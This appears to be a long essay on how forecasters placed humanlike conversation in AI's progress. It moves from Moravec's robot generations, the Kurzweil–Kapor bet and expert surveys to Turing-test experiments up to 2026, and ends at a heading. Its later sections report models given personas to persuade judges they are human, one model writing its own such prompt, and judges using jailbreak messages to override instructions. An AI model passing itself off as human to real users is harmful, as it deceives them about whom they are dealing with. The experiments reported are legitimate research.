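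Even a perfect estimate could only have predicted when the hardware would arrive. Moravec thought the programs would follow soon after, because he blamed much of AI's slow progress on a lack of computing power. He noted that from 1960 to 1990 the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS, while computing in general became vastly cheaper. Robots did improve quickly once researchers had faster machines. In 1995 a Carnegie Mellon vehicle drove itself for more than 95% of a trip across the United States.

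### Four generations of robots

Moravec expected robots to repeat the evolution of animal minds about ten million times faster. He described four generations of robots in 1991 and again, with a few changes, in 1999.

| Generation | Dates in Moravec (1991) | Animal comparison | MIPS in Moravec (1999) | Abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | Reptile | 5,000 | Does simple chores by following a fixed program |
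| Second | 2010–2020 | Small mammal | 100,000 | Learns from success, failure and training |
| Third | 2020–2030 | Monkey | 5 million | Rehearses tasks in a simulation of its surroundings and can explain what it did |
| Fourth | 2030–2040 | Human | 100 million | Reasons abstractly and generalises |

In the 1999 version, Moravec gave dates only for the first and last generations. The first would arrive perhaps by 2010, and the last, a machine of human intellect, by 2040.

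Moravec used cooking beef Stroganoff to explain the differences between generations of robots. A first-generation robot that bangs its elbow on a kitchen cabinet while chopping the beef keeps banging it until someone moves the robot or rewrites its program. A second-generation robot's program treats collisions as a kind of pain, so the robot gradually comes to favour its other arm. A third-generation robot practises the recipe many times in simulation, where it hits the cabinet and learns to avoid it before cooking the real meal.

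In the 1991 version of his forecast, Moravec expected the first generation of robots to clean bathrooms, weed lawns and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients. He knew commercial robots were far from that. He reported in 1999 that customers routinely rejected machines that worked perfectly for a month and then wedged themselves in a corner, rolled over an employee's foot or fell down the stairs. Customers wanted about six months without a serious mistake. He thought better three-dimensional maps would make robots that reliable within a few years.

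Moravec expected the third generation of robots to hold modest conversations. In his example, someone asks the robot why there are candles on the table. The robot consults its simulation of the house, its owner and itself, and answers that the owner enjoys dining by candlelight and that it enjoys pleasing the owner. It could give more detail if questioned further, but he expected it to deal only with concrete situations and people in its work area. It would need a thousand times the computing power of a robot that does chores and, by the 1991 dates, would arrive about twenty years after the robot that cleans the bathroom.

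Moravec thought talk would come this late because he expected a robot to talk by reporting what was in its model of the world, and a program without such a model had nothing to report. His robots' programs kept a map of their surroundings, and he had already remarked in 1984 that with a verbal interface they could explain that they had turned right because they doubted they would fit through the gap on the left. In 2000 he wrote that the symbols in reasoning programs are meaningless unless people interpret them. His example was a medical program that needs a doctor to type in the symptoms and carry out the treatment. He expected the third-generation robot's simulator to supply the missing connection between symbols and things. This is close to Harnad's view of grounding, although Moravec came to it as an engineer with a product schedule.

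Lizards, mice and monkeys do not hold conversations, so anyone who expects machines to develop in the order animals did will also expect conversation to come late, even without studying language.

The schedule soon slipped. In a later talk, *Robots*, Moravec moved the date for robots that do most simple chores to 2020 and the date for robots comparable to larger mammals to 2030. Robots that think like small primates would follow.

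### Where the paradox put conversation

In 1978, before the paradox had a name, Moravec wrote that computers are at their worst at the things most natural to people, "like seeing, hearing, language and common sense reasoning". By 1991 he had roughly estimated that an average computer was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas such as chess and theorem proving, and a million times less capable at perception, movement and common-sense knowledge.

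Moravec's example was a medical program that might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, because it has no model of people, diseases or bicycles. He doubted that adding the missing facts by hand would work, since each new fact can interact with all the others and the combinations multiply out of control. He mentioned Cyc, a ten-year project in Texas to write down everyday knowledge as logical sentences, which its researchers expected to number more than a hundred million. In *Ripples and Puddles* (2000) he granted that Cyc would capture broad verbal knowledge, but objected that it would lack what people know through their senses. He evidently did not think that verbal knowledge alone would make a machine very capable.

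Minsky thought conversation required even more intelligence. In *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982), he argued that anyone who can understand an ordinary conversation must already have most of the mental power of the greatest thinkers. His point was about genius, which he thought was ordinary common sense, better balanced and more fiercely motivated. If the same is true of machines, one that could follow a conversation would already have most of the abilities that genius requires.

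The psychologist Steven Pinker gave the paradox its most quoted popular form in *The Language Instinct* (1994). He wrote that the main lesson of 35 years of AI research was that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". He listed four things that a four-year-old does without effort but that had defeated engineers: recognising a face, lifting a pencil, walking across a room and answering a question. The list thus included conversation as well as perception and physical skill. Pinker warned that machines threatened the jobs of stock analysts, petrochemical engineers and parole board members, while gardeners, receptionists and cooks were safe for decades. Much of a receptionist's work is answering questions, unlike the manual work of gardeners and cooks.

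Moravec's 1998 paper comes closest to a dated forecast about open-ended dialogue. It pictures human abilities as a landscape and computing power as a rising flood. The flood had already covered the lowlands of arithmetic and rote memory, and had just reached the foothills of chess and theorem proving. The high peaks were locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction. At the rate of the time, Moravec expected the flood to cover them within another half century, and only then would machines interact as intelligently as any human "on any subject". He did not rank the peaks, so he did not predict that machines would master social interaction first. GPT-4.5's pass in a five-minute Turing test does not prove his date wrong, because his standard was much more demanding.

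Language was an awkward case for Moravec's paradox because the two usual explanations for the paradox lead to opposite predictions. Brooks concluded that language should be easy for machines because it evolved recently, while Minsky and Pinker concluded that it should be hard because nearly everyone uses it without effort. The two explanations agree about sight and chess, and the paradox was a good guide to both. Someone who relied on it in 1999 would have been right to expect that a computer could beat any grandmaster long before a robot could reliably do laundry, but would have had no good reason to expect a fluent chatbot before either a capable robot or an agent that could work alone for a week.

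Later versions of the paradox fit the actual order better, partly because they claim less. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* introduces it as the one principle people have for telling which tasks are easy for AI. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) observes that how hard a task is for people is at best weakly related to how hard it is for AI. Erdil's version is consistent with conversation coming either first or last.

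## Surveys, bets and job forecasts about the order, 2002 to 2023

Moravec's paradox gave little help in placing conversation in the order in which AI would gain abilities. Between 2002 and 2023, forecasters addressed the question more directly in a bet, several surveys and a study of jobs. They often put conversation, or tasks close to it, after household chores, though prize-winning research in science and mathematics tended to come later still. Many gave no order because they forecast a single date for "human-level" AI, when machines could do more or less everything.

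### The Kurzweil and Kapor bet

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The stake is $20,000, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, and the winner chooses a charity to receive it.

Their test is much harder than the five-minute game in Turing's forecast. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules. Three judges each interview four hidden candidates, one computer and three people, by text chat for two hours per candidate, or 24 hours in total. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. Each judge also ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must match or beat the median rank of at least two of the people. A computer that fooled all three judges would therefore still fail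 if each of them ranked it below two of the people.

The two men disagreed about when a computer would pass the test, but they agreed that it would count as having shown human-level intelligence if the judges could not reliably tell it from a human.

Kapor (2002) thought it would be extremely hard for a machine to pass for human in conversation because the judge may ask about anything in human experience. In *Why I Think I Will Win*, he wrote that he could imagine a machine getting a perfect score on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, or winning the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, since both rely on remembering facts. He found it far harder to imagine one passing for human without a body, senses or feelings. His order therefore put exams and quizzes first and conversation much later, if ever.

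Kapor's best argument was against Kurzweil's plan to give the machine much of its knowledge by having it read scanned books. He replied that people learn mainly from experience, and that most of what they know about bodies, perception and emotion is tacit, meaning nobody has written it down. He thought a machine that had read a whole library would be a kind of idiot savant, and that a judge would catch it by asking about things missing from the books. French had made a similar argument about associations that come from living in a human body. Kapor's version is easier to check because it is a claim about what text contains. GPT-4.5's results in five-minute games with ordinary judges count against it, but two hours with a judge determined to expose the machine would be a better test.

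Kurzweil (2002), in *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, said Kapor's most compelling point was the one about book learning. He answered that machines would also have bodies, real or virtual, and would learn from dealing with people. He expected engineers to achieve this by working out how the brain works, focusing mainly on emotion because he considered responding to it the most complex thing people do.

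Kurzweil also thought that passing the test would take greater-than-human intelligence, because a machine has no childhood or family to talk about. It must invent a life and defend it under questioning, which is harder than remembering a real one. By this reasoning, humanlike conversation comes very late, after machines have overtaken people in other ways. Kurzweil and the sceptic therefore both put it near the end of the order, and disagreed mainly about whether it would arrive by 2029. GPT-4.5's teenage persona suggests that an invented character can be fairly easy to defend in a five-minute game, though keeping it up for two hours would be much harder.

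Kurzweil did not claim to have won his bet when Eugene Goostman made headlines in 2014. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reported that he found the program lacking, posted a transcript of a chat with it, and expected a long period of dubious claims that computers had passed. By September 2025, forecasters on the public site Metaculus gave an 85% chance that a computer would pass in time for him to win (*Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor Longbet?*, 2020).

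### Nobel prizes before small talk

In March 2009 Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference in Washington on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI as broadly capable as a person. They asked when AI would reach four milestones: passing a Turing test, solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil (about nine years old), doing Nobel-quality science, and surpassing human intelligence (*How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, 2010). All but four of the participants were doing AI research, and six were PhD students. People who travel to a conference on AGI are probably more optimistic about it than most.

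Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016) reports the AGI-09 survey's median dates for a 50% chance of each milestone as 2030 for the third-grade exam, 2040 for the Turing test and 2045 for Nobel-level work. This is the survey that most clearly puts conversation in the middle. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives the median dates for a 10% and a 90% chance of passing the Turing test as 2020 and 2075, a range far wider than the five years between the 50% dates for the Turing test and Nobel-level work.

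The participants agreed that superhuman AI would not come before the other milestones, but they agreed on little else about the order. Their disagreement surprised Goertzel and colleagues, who might have expected casual conversation to come well before Nobel-level work, as it does in a person's life. One participant thought Nobel-level work would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine that passes must "skillfully hide such mental superiorities". Another thought the two needed the same kinds of intelligence, but that a machine passing for human also has to fake irrationality, imperfection and emotion. A third pointed out that people get bored, let their minds wander and think about sex, and that a machine doing science would be better off without these distractions.

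These participants were right that passing for human takes some pretending, though they seem to have overestimated how hard it would be. A programmer would struggle to write each human quirk by hand, but a language model learns from human writing that contains an enormous number of quirks, and GPT-4.5 needed only an instruction about which ones to display. The participants also assumed that the machine would have superior abilities to hide. A machine might pass for human in a chat without being able to do anything that deserves a Nobel prize.

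One participant came close to describing what later happened, saying that AI might pass the third-grade exam first through "advances in natural language processing", without being as intelligent as a third-grade child. On this view, skill with language can develop ahead of the rest of intelligence, presumably in conversation as well as in school exams.

None of the four milestones required physical skill, so the median forecasts don't show whether participants expected it before or after conversation. When the researchers asked about robot bodies, a few participants strongly favoured robotics as the way to AGI, while the rest thought it was probably unnecessary. Brooks's plan to build the body first was therefore a minority view in this group. One participant expected computers to do virtually all the work of doctors, lawyers, scientists and programmers within thirty years, for pennies an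 hour, and thought AGI would then lead to the automation of manual work by bringing down the cost of capable robots.

It is also unclear how hard a conversation the participants had in mind. Some asked which Turing test was meant, and the researchers told them to think of one lasting an hour, since a chatbot might get through five minutes by trickery. Others may not have asked. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) reported in their later journal article, *How long until human-level AI?*, that the experts disagreed strongly about both the timing and the order of milestones.

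Other researchers then used the 2040 date as a forecast for human-level AI in general. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) lists it in a table with dates for machines that can do most human professions or every task. Müller and Bostrom explained that the AGI-09 survey assumed the Turing test captures "all and only the intelligent behavior of humans". Under that assumption, humanlike conversation and human-level AI are the same event, so it makes no sense to ask which will come first. This may be why so few of the 20 surveys known to AI Impacts included a separate question about conversation.

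### Jobs that need a human touch

Economists approached the order by asking which jobs computers could take over. In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) argued that with enough data it was already possible to automate almost any task, unless it involved one of three "engineering bottlenecks": perceiving and handling objects, creativity, and social intelligence, as in negotiation, persuasion and care.

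They built this into a simple model of the economy:

Q = (L_S + C)^(1−β) × L_NS^β

Q is total output, L_S is the work that computers can take over, C is the computers themselves, and L_NS is the sum of the manual, creative and social work behind the three bottlenecks. The number β, between 0 and 1, measures how much output depends on L_NS. Because the model adds C to L_S, a computer can directly replace a worker in the first group, and will as soon as it is cheaper. Nothing can replace L_NS. In the model, a plumber and a diplomat are therefore safe for the same kind of reason, and it doesn't predict which of them will lose that protection first.

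To apply the idea to real jobs, the two researchers labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, according to a set of Osborne's slides. A statistical model then classified all 702 occupations, which led to their well-known estimate that 47% of jobs were at risk.

Frey and Osborne's reasons for thinking manual work would be hard to automate have held up. Homes are cluttered and full of irregular objects, while warehouses and hospitals have room for large wheeled machines. A robot has to notice when it has dropped something and recover. Soft hands with a good sense of touch are difficult to build. Frey and Osborne expected such problems to last at least another decade or two. They also noted that engineers could sometimes avoid a problem by changing the surroundings, as Kiva Systems did when it put bar-code stickers on warehouse floors so that robots could track their location.

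In the paper, talking seemed safe from automation only when a worker had to win over, comfort or bargain with a particular person. Telemarketers were among the workers most at risk, presumably because so much of what they say is routine. The paper also described a company whose automated phone system cost 60 to 80 percent less than an outsourced call centre.

In 2023, Frey and Osborne revisited the three bottlenecks in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*. They recalled that weak progress in "even basic text communication" had led them to treat jobs needing human-level social intelligence as safe. They now thought AI could potentially take over social tasks that people could do remotely. They still considered tasks that require meeting someone in person safe, because language models have no bodies. As in 2013, they also considered complex manual work safe.

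In 2013 the two men wrote that to make a subtle joke, a computer would need a store of knowledge as rich as a person's and some way of measuring how good the joke was. They did not expect anyone to combine the two soon, but ten years later they observed that language models had both. The models had read more text than a person could get through in a thousand lifetimes, and engineers used people's ratings to steer them towards better answers.

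The 2013 study supported two different forecasts for programming. Its model put software engineers at low risk, as the 2023 article notes, but its survey of the technology says that their work "may soon largely be computerisable".

The reappraisal also contained new forecasts, some of which were soon outdated. Frey and Osborne suspected that language models were already near their limits. They also argued that generative AI should not be thought of as an automation technology, because a person had to write the instructions, choose among the results and usually edit them. That was true of most uses of ChatGPT in 2023, but it does not fit the agents of 2026.

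### What machine-learning researchers expected

The best evidence about order comes from a survey that asked researchers to predict when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. In May and June 2016, for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. A random subset of respondents answered each question, estimating when a machine could feasibly do the task, whether or not anyone used one for it.

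Some respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of success, while others gave the chance of success by specified years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and took the year when the average reached 50%. The table gives those medians for some of the most relevant milestones.

| Milestone | Number of respondents | Median years from 2016 | Approximate year |
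|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee | 30 | 5.6 | 2022 |
| Provide telephone banking as well as human operators | 31 | 8.2 | 2024 |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions | 35 | 8.4 | 2024 |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets high grades | 42 | 9.6 | 2026 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 38 | 9.8 | 2026 |
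| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets with a two-legged robot | 28 | 11.8 | 2028 |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 27 | 33 | 2049 |
| Match the best human entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 45 | 33.8 | 2050 |
| Routinely prove theorems that top journals would publish | 31 | 43.4 | 2059 |

None of the 32 milestones is open conversation or passing for human. Telephone banking, the closest, requires a machine to handle one-off requests, such as a replacement card or help with the bank's website, without annoying customers more than a human operator would. The essay and the factual questions, such as why the lights dim when somebody turns on the microwave, cover other things that people now ask chatbots to do. These researchers expected all three tasks to come after folding laundry, before a robot that outruns people, and decades before a bestselling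 novel or original mathematics.

The gap between laundry and telephone banking is only 2.6 years, and each question had about thirty answers, often from different people. This is too little evidence to show that the field as a whole expected laundry first. The gap of nearly 38 years between laundry and mathematics research is much harder to attribute to chance.

The wording of the questions could also change the answers considerably. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues repeated the survey in 2019 and reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) that waiting times for human-level AI were 57% shorter when people were asked for the year matching a given probability than when they were asked for the probability matching a given year, though the two questions should be equivalent. Grace and colleagues averaged the two kinds of answer, which is reasonable but doesn't show which of them people believed.

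The people who dated the laundry milestone were also mostly not roboticists. Grace and colleagues admitted that different groups of experts might disagree about particular tasks even if they agreed about AI in general. Toby Walsh put a similar question about AI in general to both groups in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), and they roughly agreed. The median 50% date was 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for robotics experts. Working with robots apparently made little difference to the overall date, but it might still have led people to expect a later date for folding laundry.

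The 2016 survey's closest measure of autonomy is its questions about whole jobs, since a job is a long series of connected tasks. The researchers expected machines to be able to do a truck driver's job by about 2027 and a surgeon's by about 2053. They expected full automation of their own job, AI research, to take much longer, with a median of 80 years among those who had been undergraduates in Europe, 109 years for Asia and 124 for North America.

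Those last answers don't fit well with the rest. The same survey defined "high-level machine intelligence" as machines doing *every* task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI research consists of tasks, so it should be automatable by then at the latest. Yet the Asian group expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years and the North American group in 74, decades before their dates for automating AI research. Different subsets of respondents got different questions, but random differences between them are unlikely to explain gaps of fifty years or more. Respondents seem to have thought about "tasks" and "jobs" differently and never compared the answers. Inferring an order from such a survey calls for caution, because the respondents were not ranking the milestones against each other.

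### The surveys of 2019 to 2023

The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues drew 296 usable responses from a new group of machine-learning researchers. They also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016 and matched 49 of them with their earlier replies. These 49 people's date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076, though the change could easily be random variation in so small a group.

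Forecasts for some individual milestones moved the other way. The predicted date for AI to write a bestselling novel moved from 2059 to 2034. (Grace and colleagues had given 2049 for this milestone, probably because the two teams combined the answers differently.) Researchers also became more optimistic about AI assembling LEGO and composing a hit song. Zhang and colleagues suggested that the change for novels might reflect advances in language processing based on the transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models.

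By the later team's method, the 2016 forecasts put the novel in 2059 and high-level machine intelligence in 2058. Researchers evidently thought that a machine able to write a bestseller would be able to do nearly everything else. In 2019, researchers expected the novel in 2034 and human-level AI, under a slightly easier definition, in 2060, about a quarter of a century later. This is one of the clearest signs that experts had begun to see language as separable from other abilities, three years before ChatGPT.

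Two larger surveys followed, in 2022 and 2023. According to AI Impacts, the date for a 50% chance of human-level AI moved thirteen years earlier between them, from 2060 to 2047, while the date for a 10% chance moved only from 2029 to 2027. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) gives the total number of participants in 2023 as 2,778, though AI Impacts counts 1,714 for the forecast itself.

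After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many researchers probably took its ability to converse as a sign that other abilities were closer too. But the change in forecasts between the 2022 and 2023 surveys may also reflect their different samples. The organisers of the 2022 survey approached authors from two conferences, while those of the 2023 survey approached authors from six conferences and journals, and only 15% responded.

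### Metaculus's bundled question

Forecasters on Metaculus have spent years dating "the first general AI system", which they define by a list of achievements. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, a copy of the question on a prediction market, gives the list. A single system must do all of the following:

- pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try hard to unmask it and everyone can send text, images and audio
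- control a robot that assembles a detailed model of a 1970s Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, from written instructions
- answer at least 90% of questions correctly on average across many fields of expertise, and at least 75% in each field
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt

The system must also be unified enough to, for instance, describe its progress while building the car. This rules out a chatbot and a factory robot packaged together without being integrated.

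In the second half of 2026, the median forecast from about 1,900 people on Metaculus was 8 November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. The question requires all the achievements, so the forecast is for the date of the last one, but it does not show which one people expect to come last.

The median for the bundle can be later than the median for every item in it. Suppose forecasters gave the Turing test and the model car a 50% chance each of arriving by the end of 2029, and considered them unrelated. The chance of having both by then would be 25%, so the median for the pair would be later. If forecasters thought the same advance would produce both, that chance would be closer to 50%. A bundled forecast therefore depends on how closely forecasters think conversation and physical skill are linked, as well as on when they expect each.

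A separate Metaculus question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), gives a rough date for conversation alone. In October 2025 its median forecast was 10 May 2029, about eighteen months before the current forecast date for the general question. The gap is only weak evidence that forecasters expect the robot task to be completed last, because the Turing test question had just 175 forecasters and the two figures come from different times. If the forecasters are right about the long conversation, the general question could still stay open until a robot has built the Ferrari, or until its developers can credibly state that it could.

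## How language models learned to converse and passed as human, 2017 to 2026

Engineers built the programs that eventually passed for human by training them to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, training them again to follow instructions, and then prompting them to play a character. Kurzweil had instead expected engineers to build a conversing machine by figuring out how the brain works, and Moravec had expected robots to talk by describing their surroundings.

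### Scripted chatbots, 1966 to 2019

For half a century before that, programmers mostly wrote chatbots' replies by hand, or wrote the rules for producing them. ELIZA's rules look for keywords. If someone types "I am worried about my sister", a rule can match "I am", change "my" to "your" and fit the rest into a template to produce "How long have you been worried about your sister?" If no rule matches, the program prints something like "Please go on."

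ELIZA's best-known script imitates a psychotherapist, who can answer almost anything with a question. Other programmers picked characters that would excuse odd replies. *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1972 test in which physicians had difficulty telling transcripts of Parry, a program that imitated a paranoid patient, from those of real people. Eugene Goostman, the program that made headlines in 2014, posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine. In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recalls asking it whether it read *The New Yorker*. It replied that it read so many books it couldn't remember which.

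From 1991 to 2019 chatbots competed for the Loebner Prize, an annual contest founded by Hugh Loebner. At first each judge could discuss only one topic, which the hidden partner chose. The best program each year won a bronze medal and a few thousand dollars. From 1994 the contest also offered a silver medal and $25,000 to any program that convinced half the jury it was human, but no program ever won it. The organisers also made the $100,000 grand prize harder to win by requiring something like Harnad's robotic test, because some chatbots were getting better at the game without showing any ability to think. *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) cites a 2012 survey of the entrants, which found that they relied largely on prepared responses and often lost the thread when a question was open-ended or ambiguous.

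### Predicting the next word

In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, a neural network design that can use every earlier word in a passage to predict the next one. Older designs usually read a passage one word at a time and tended to lose information about distant words. Engineers train language models on vast amounts of text from the internet (Dolan, 2026, *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*).

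During training, the network receives the start of a text and gives a probability to every possible next word. (Strictly, it works with pieces of text that may be shorter than a word.) The training program then checks how much probability the network gave to the word that really came next. For a text of T words, w₁ to w_T, the total error is:

L = −[log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(w_T | w₁, …, w_(T−1))]

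Here P(w₂ | w₁) is the probability the network gave to the second word after receiving the first. If the network gave every correct word a probability of 1, L would be zero, and L grows as those probabilities shrink. After each batch of text, the training program changes the network's adjustable numbers slightly to lower L. Nobody has to label the text, because the next word is already in it.

Lowering L takes more than knowing which words are common. Suppose this sentence turns up in the training text:

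*ugh my nan grew up in Lisbon and she still shouts at the telly in Portuguese*

After "she still", English grammar requires "shouts", so a network that doesn't account for grammar puts too much probability on "shout". After "at the", "telly" and "television" are both grammatical, but "ugh" and "nan" suggest an informal British writer, so a network that uses these clues can give "telly" a higher probability.

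Predicting the last word requires knowledge of facts. A network that had learned only grammar might spread its probability over "English", "Spanish", "pyjamas" and hundreds of other words, giving "Portuguese" 1%, for an error of −log(0.01), or about 4.6. A network that used "Lisbon", nine words earlier, might give "Portuguese" 80%, for an error of about 0.2. These percentages are invented, but they show why training favours networks that capture grammar, facts and the kind of person who is writing.

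Training requires only that the network's predictions improve, so none of this proves that it represents a grandmother the way a person would. But predicting what a certain kind of person would say next is very useful for conversation, because a reply continues the dialogue so far.

### Instruction training and the assistant's manner

A network with only this training continues text, so it does not always answer questions. Given "What is the capital of Peru?", it may produce four more quiz questions, because such questions appear in lists on many web pages.

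Instruction training deals with this in two stages. First, people write good answers to many sample requests, and engineers continue the next-word training on these examples. Next, the model produces several answers to each of many other requests, and people rank them. Engineers train a second network to predict the rankings, then adjust the language model so its answers score well with that network. OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 in early 2022, months before it released ChatGPT.

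People ranking answers for a general assistant tend to prefer polite, complete and correctly punctuated ones. Training on these rankings made models much easier to talk to and, as a side effect, made them write in a way that few people do when chatting with a stranger.

A persona prompt is a passage at the start of a model's input that describes a character to play. It can change the model's manner without further training. It alters none of the numbers in the network, but it affects every later prediction, much as "nan" earlier in a text makes "telly" more likely.

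### The first tests of language models

The first large tests used the two-party game. *Who are you?* (2026) summarises an online version from 2023 in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model playing a character. Players correctly identified which it was 68% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time when their partner was a language model.

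Jones and Bergen ran their first such study in late 2023, testing each model with several prompts. With its most successful prompt, GPT-4 was judged human in 49.7% of its games, compared with 66% for real people. The choice of prompt made an enormous difference even then. As Temtsin and colleagues point out, ELIZA did better than GPT-4 with three of its eight prompts and the older GPT-3.5 with all four of its prompts. GPT-4 was far more capable than ELIZA by almost any other measure, so the game evidently did not rank programs by general ability.

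Temtsin and colleagues wanted to follow Turing's original instructions more closely, so each of their 37 judges talked to a person and to GPT-4-Turbo side by side, with no time limit. All but one identified the machine. For comparison, the researchers ran Turing's game in which a man pretends to be a woman, and judges picked out the man only 43% of the time.

GPT-4-Turbo therefore failed badly, but its prompt may have been partly to blame. The model was told to use formal language, keep answers to two sentences at most, and make frequent grammatical mistakes, which is an odd way for a student to chat. Rahimov and colleagues attribute the judges' success to the longer games, which averaged about 14 minutes. Temtsin and colleagues found no relation between game length and the judges' accuracy, but the judges were wrong about the machine only once, so there was hardly any chance of finding one.

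### The three-party experiments

Jones and Bergen first reported their experiments in March 2025 and gave the full account in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). They recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human the judge had to identify.

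The judge saw two chats on a split screen and sent messages of up to 300 characters. After at most five minutes, the judge chose which partner they thought was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. The researchers delayed the machines' replies according to message length so that speed alone would not reveal which partner was the machine. They analysed 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages over 4.2 minutes.

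GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B played with and without a persona. Both prompts included a description of the game, a list of recent news, and instructions that the model was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human. The persona prompt added the withdrawn, slangy 19-year-old, who was also supposed to know internet culture. The table shows how often judges picked each machine as the human.

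| Machine | Students | Prolific participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The researchers counted a machine as passing if its score was not significantly below 50%. This criterion is weak on its own, because a machine would also pass if the judges paid no attention. ELIZA scored well below chance in both groups, which rules out inattention. Both models passed with the persona. Without it, they clearly failed with the students, but their scores with the Prolific participants were too close to 50% to give a clear result.

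GPT-4.5's score of 73% is odd in a test of indistinguishability. Rahimov and colleagues argue that judges should never pick a machine as the human more often than they pick the real person, and that a score above 50% means something went wrong with the experiment. Jones and Bergen reply that judges compare each partner with their own idea of how people and machines behave, which some partners fit better than others. This seems right, but it also means that GPT-4.5 did not behave just like the people it played against, and that judges noticed a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. LLaMa's 56% is closer to real indistinguishability, though its score varied more between the two groups.

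### What the judges asked

Most judges made small talk. They asked about daily life or personal details in 61% of games and about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. Only 12% of games included the questions about knowledge and reasoning that Turing had imagined, such as sums or chess.

Questions about the weather and human experience were among the least effective at telling models from people. This is awkward for Harnad, who thought a machine without senses would struggle to say whether the moon was visible, and for French, who expected its lack of a body to give it away. Both recommended these kinds of questions, though neither had ordinary judges and five-minute games in mind. Jones and Bergen suggest that models find such questions easy because so much of their training text describes what it feels like to be in love or to have the wind in one's face.

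Judges did best when they typed something strange, such as random letters, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to override the model's instructions. Few tried either, and those who did may simply have been better judges.

When judges explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned their partner's writing style (27%) or the flow of the conversation (23%). One of the most accurate reasons they gave for judging a partner human was that it didn't know something "any AI should know". Some judges picked ELIZA as the human because they thought it was too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

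### What the persona changed

GPT-4.5 used the same network with and without the persona, so it must already have been able to write convincingly enough to pass as human, but its default style showed judges that it was a machine. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that models could appear human but were perhaps less able to work out what that required.

A newer model, ChatGPT 5.2, was able to design its own human character. In May 2026, Segersven and Henttonen used it in a three-party test in Finnish (*Cultural Competence in Context*, 2026). They told the model about the experiment and asked it to write its own prompt. It described a young Finn who types quickly on a phone, forgets details and sometimes avoids the question. It also listed habits to avoid, including using lists, balancing arguments carefully, constantly giving friendly approval and understanding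 everything too fast. These habits are a fair description of the manner that instruction training produces. People still had to ask for the prompt, and advice on making chatbots sound human had been online for years.

Marcus sees the persona as a trick in the tradition of Eugene Goostman. He is partly right, since a shy teenager who writes short replies gives a judge less to examine. But GPT-4.5's persona mostly hid abilities, such as answering nearly any question at length in perfect English, rather than covering for the program's limitations as Goostman's did. Marcus also writes that ChatGPT without a persona lost to ELIZA. Only GPT-4o did, by two percentage points. GPT-4.5 without a persona scored 13 points higher than ELIZA, although the lead was not statistically significant in either group of judges.

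Jones and Bergen argue that tricks alone could not be enough, because the machine has to seem more human than a real person in the same game. The real people had no coaching, though, which weakens this argument. The researchers suggest these people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play a slangy 19-year-old.

The persona fooled readers, but the machines' writing still differed from people's in ways software could detect. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested automated judges on 557 pairs of conversations from the experiments. GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns typical of language models, picked the human in 89% of pairs, compared with 55% for the original human judges. Its accuracy held up when the machine had a persona. The accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6, which read the conversations much as a person would,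 fell from 96% without the persona to 59% with it. GPTZero's success does not undo the milestone, which depends on human judges.

### Longer games, better judges and speech

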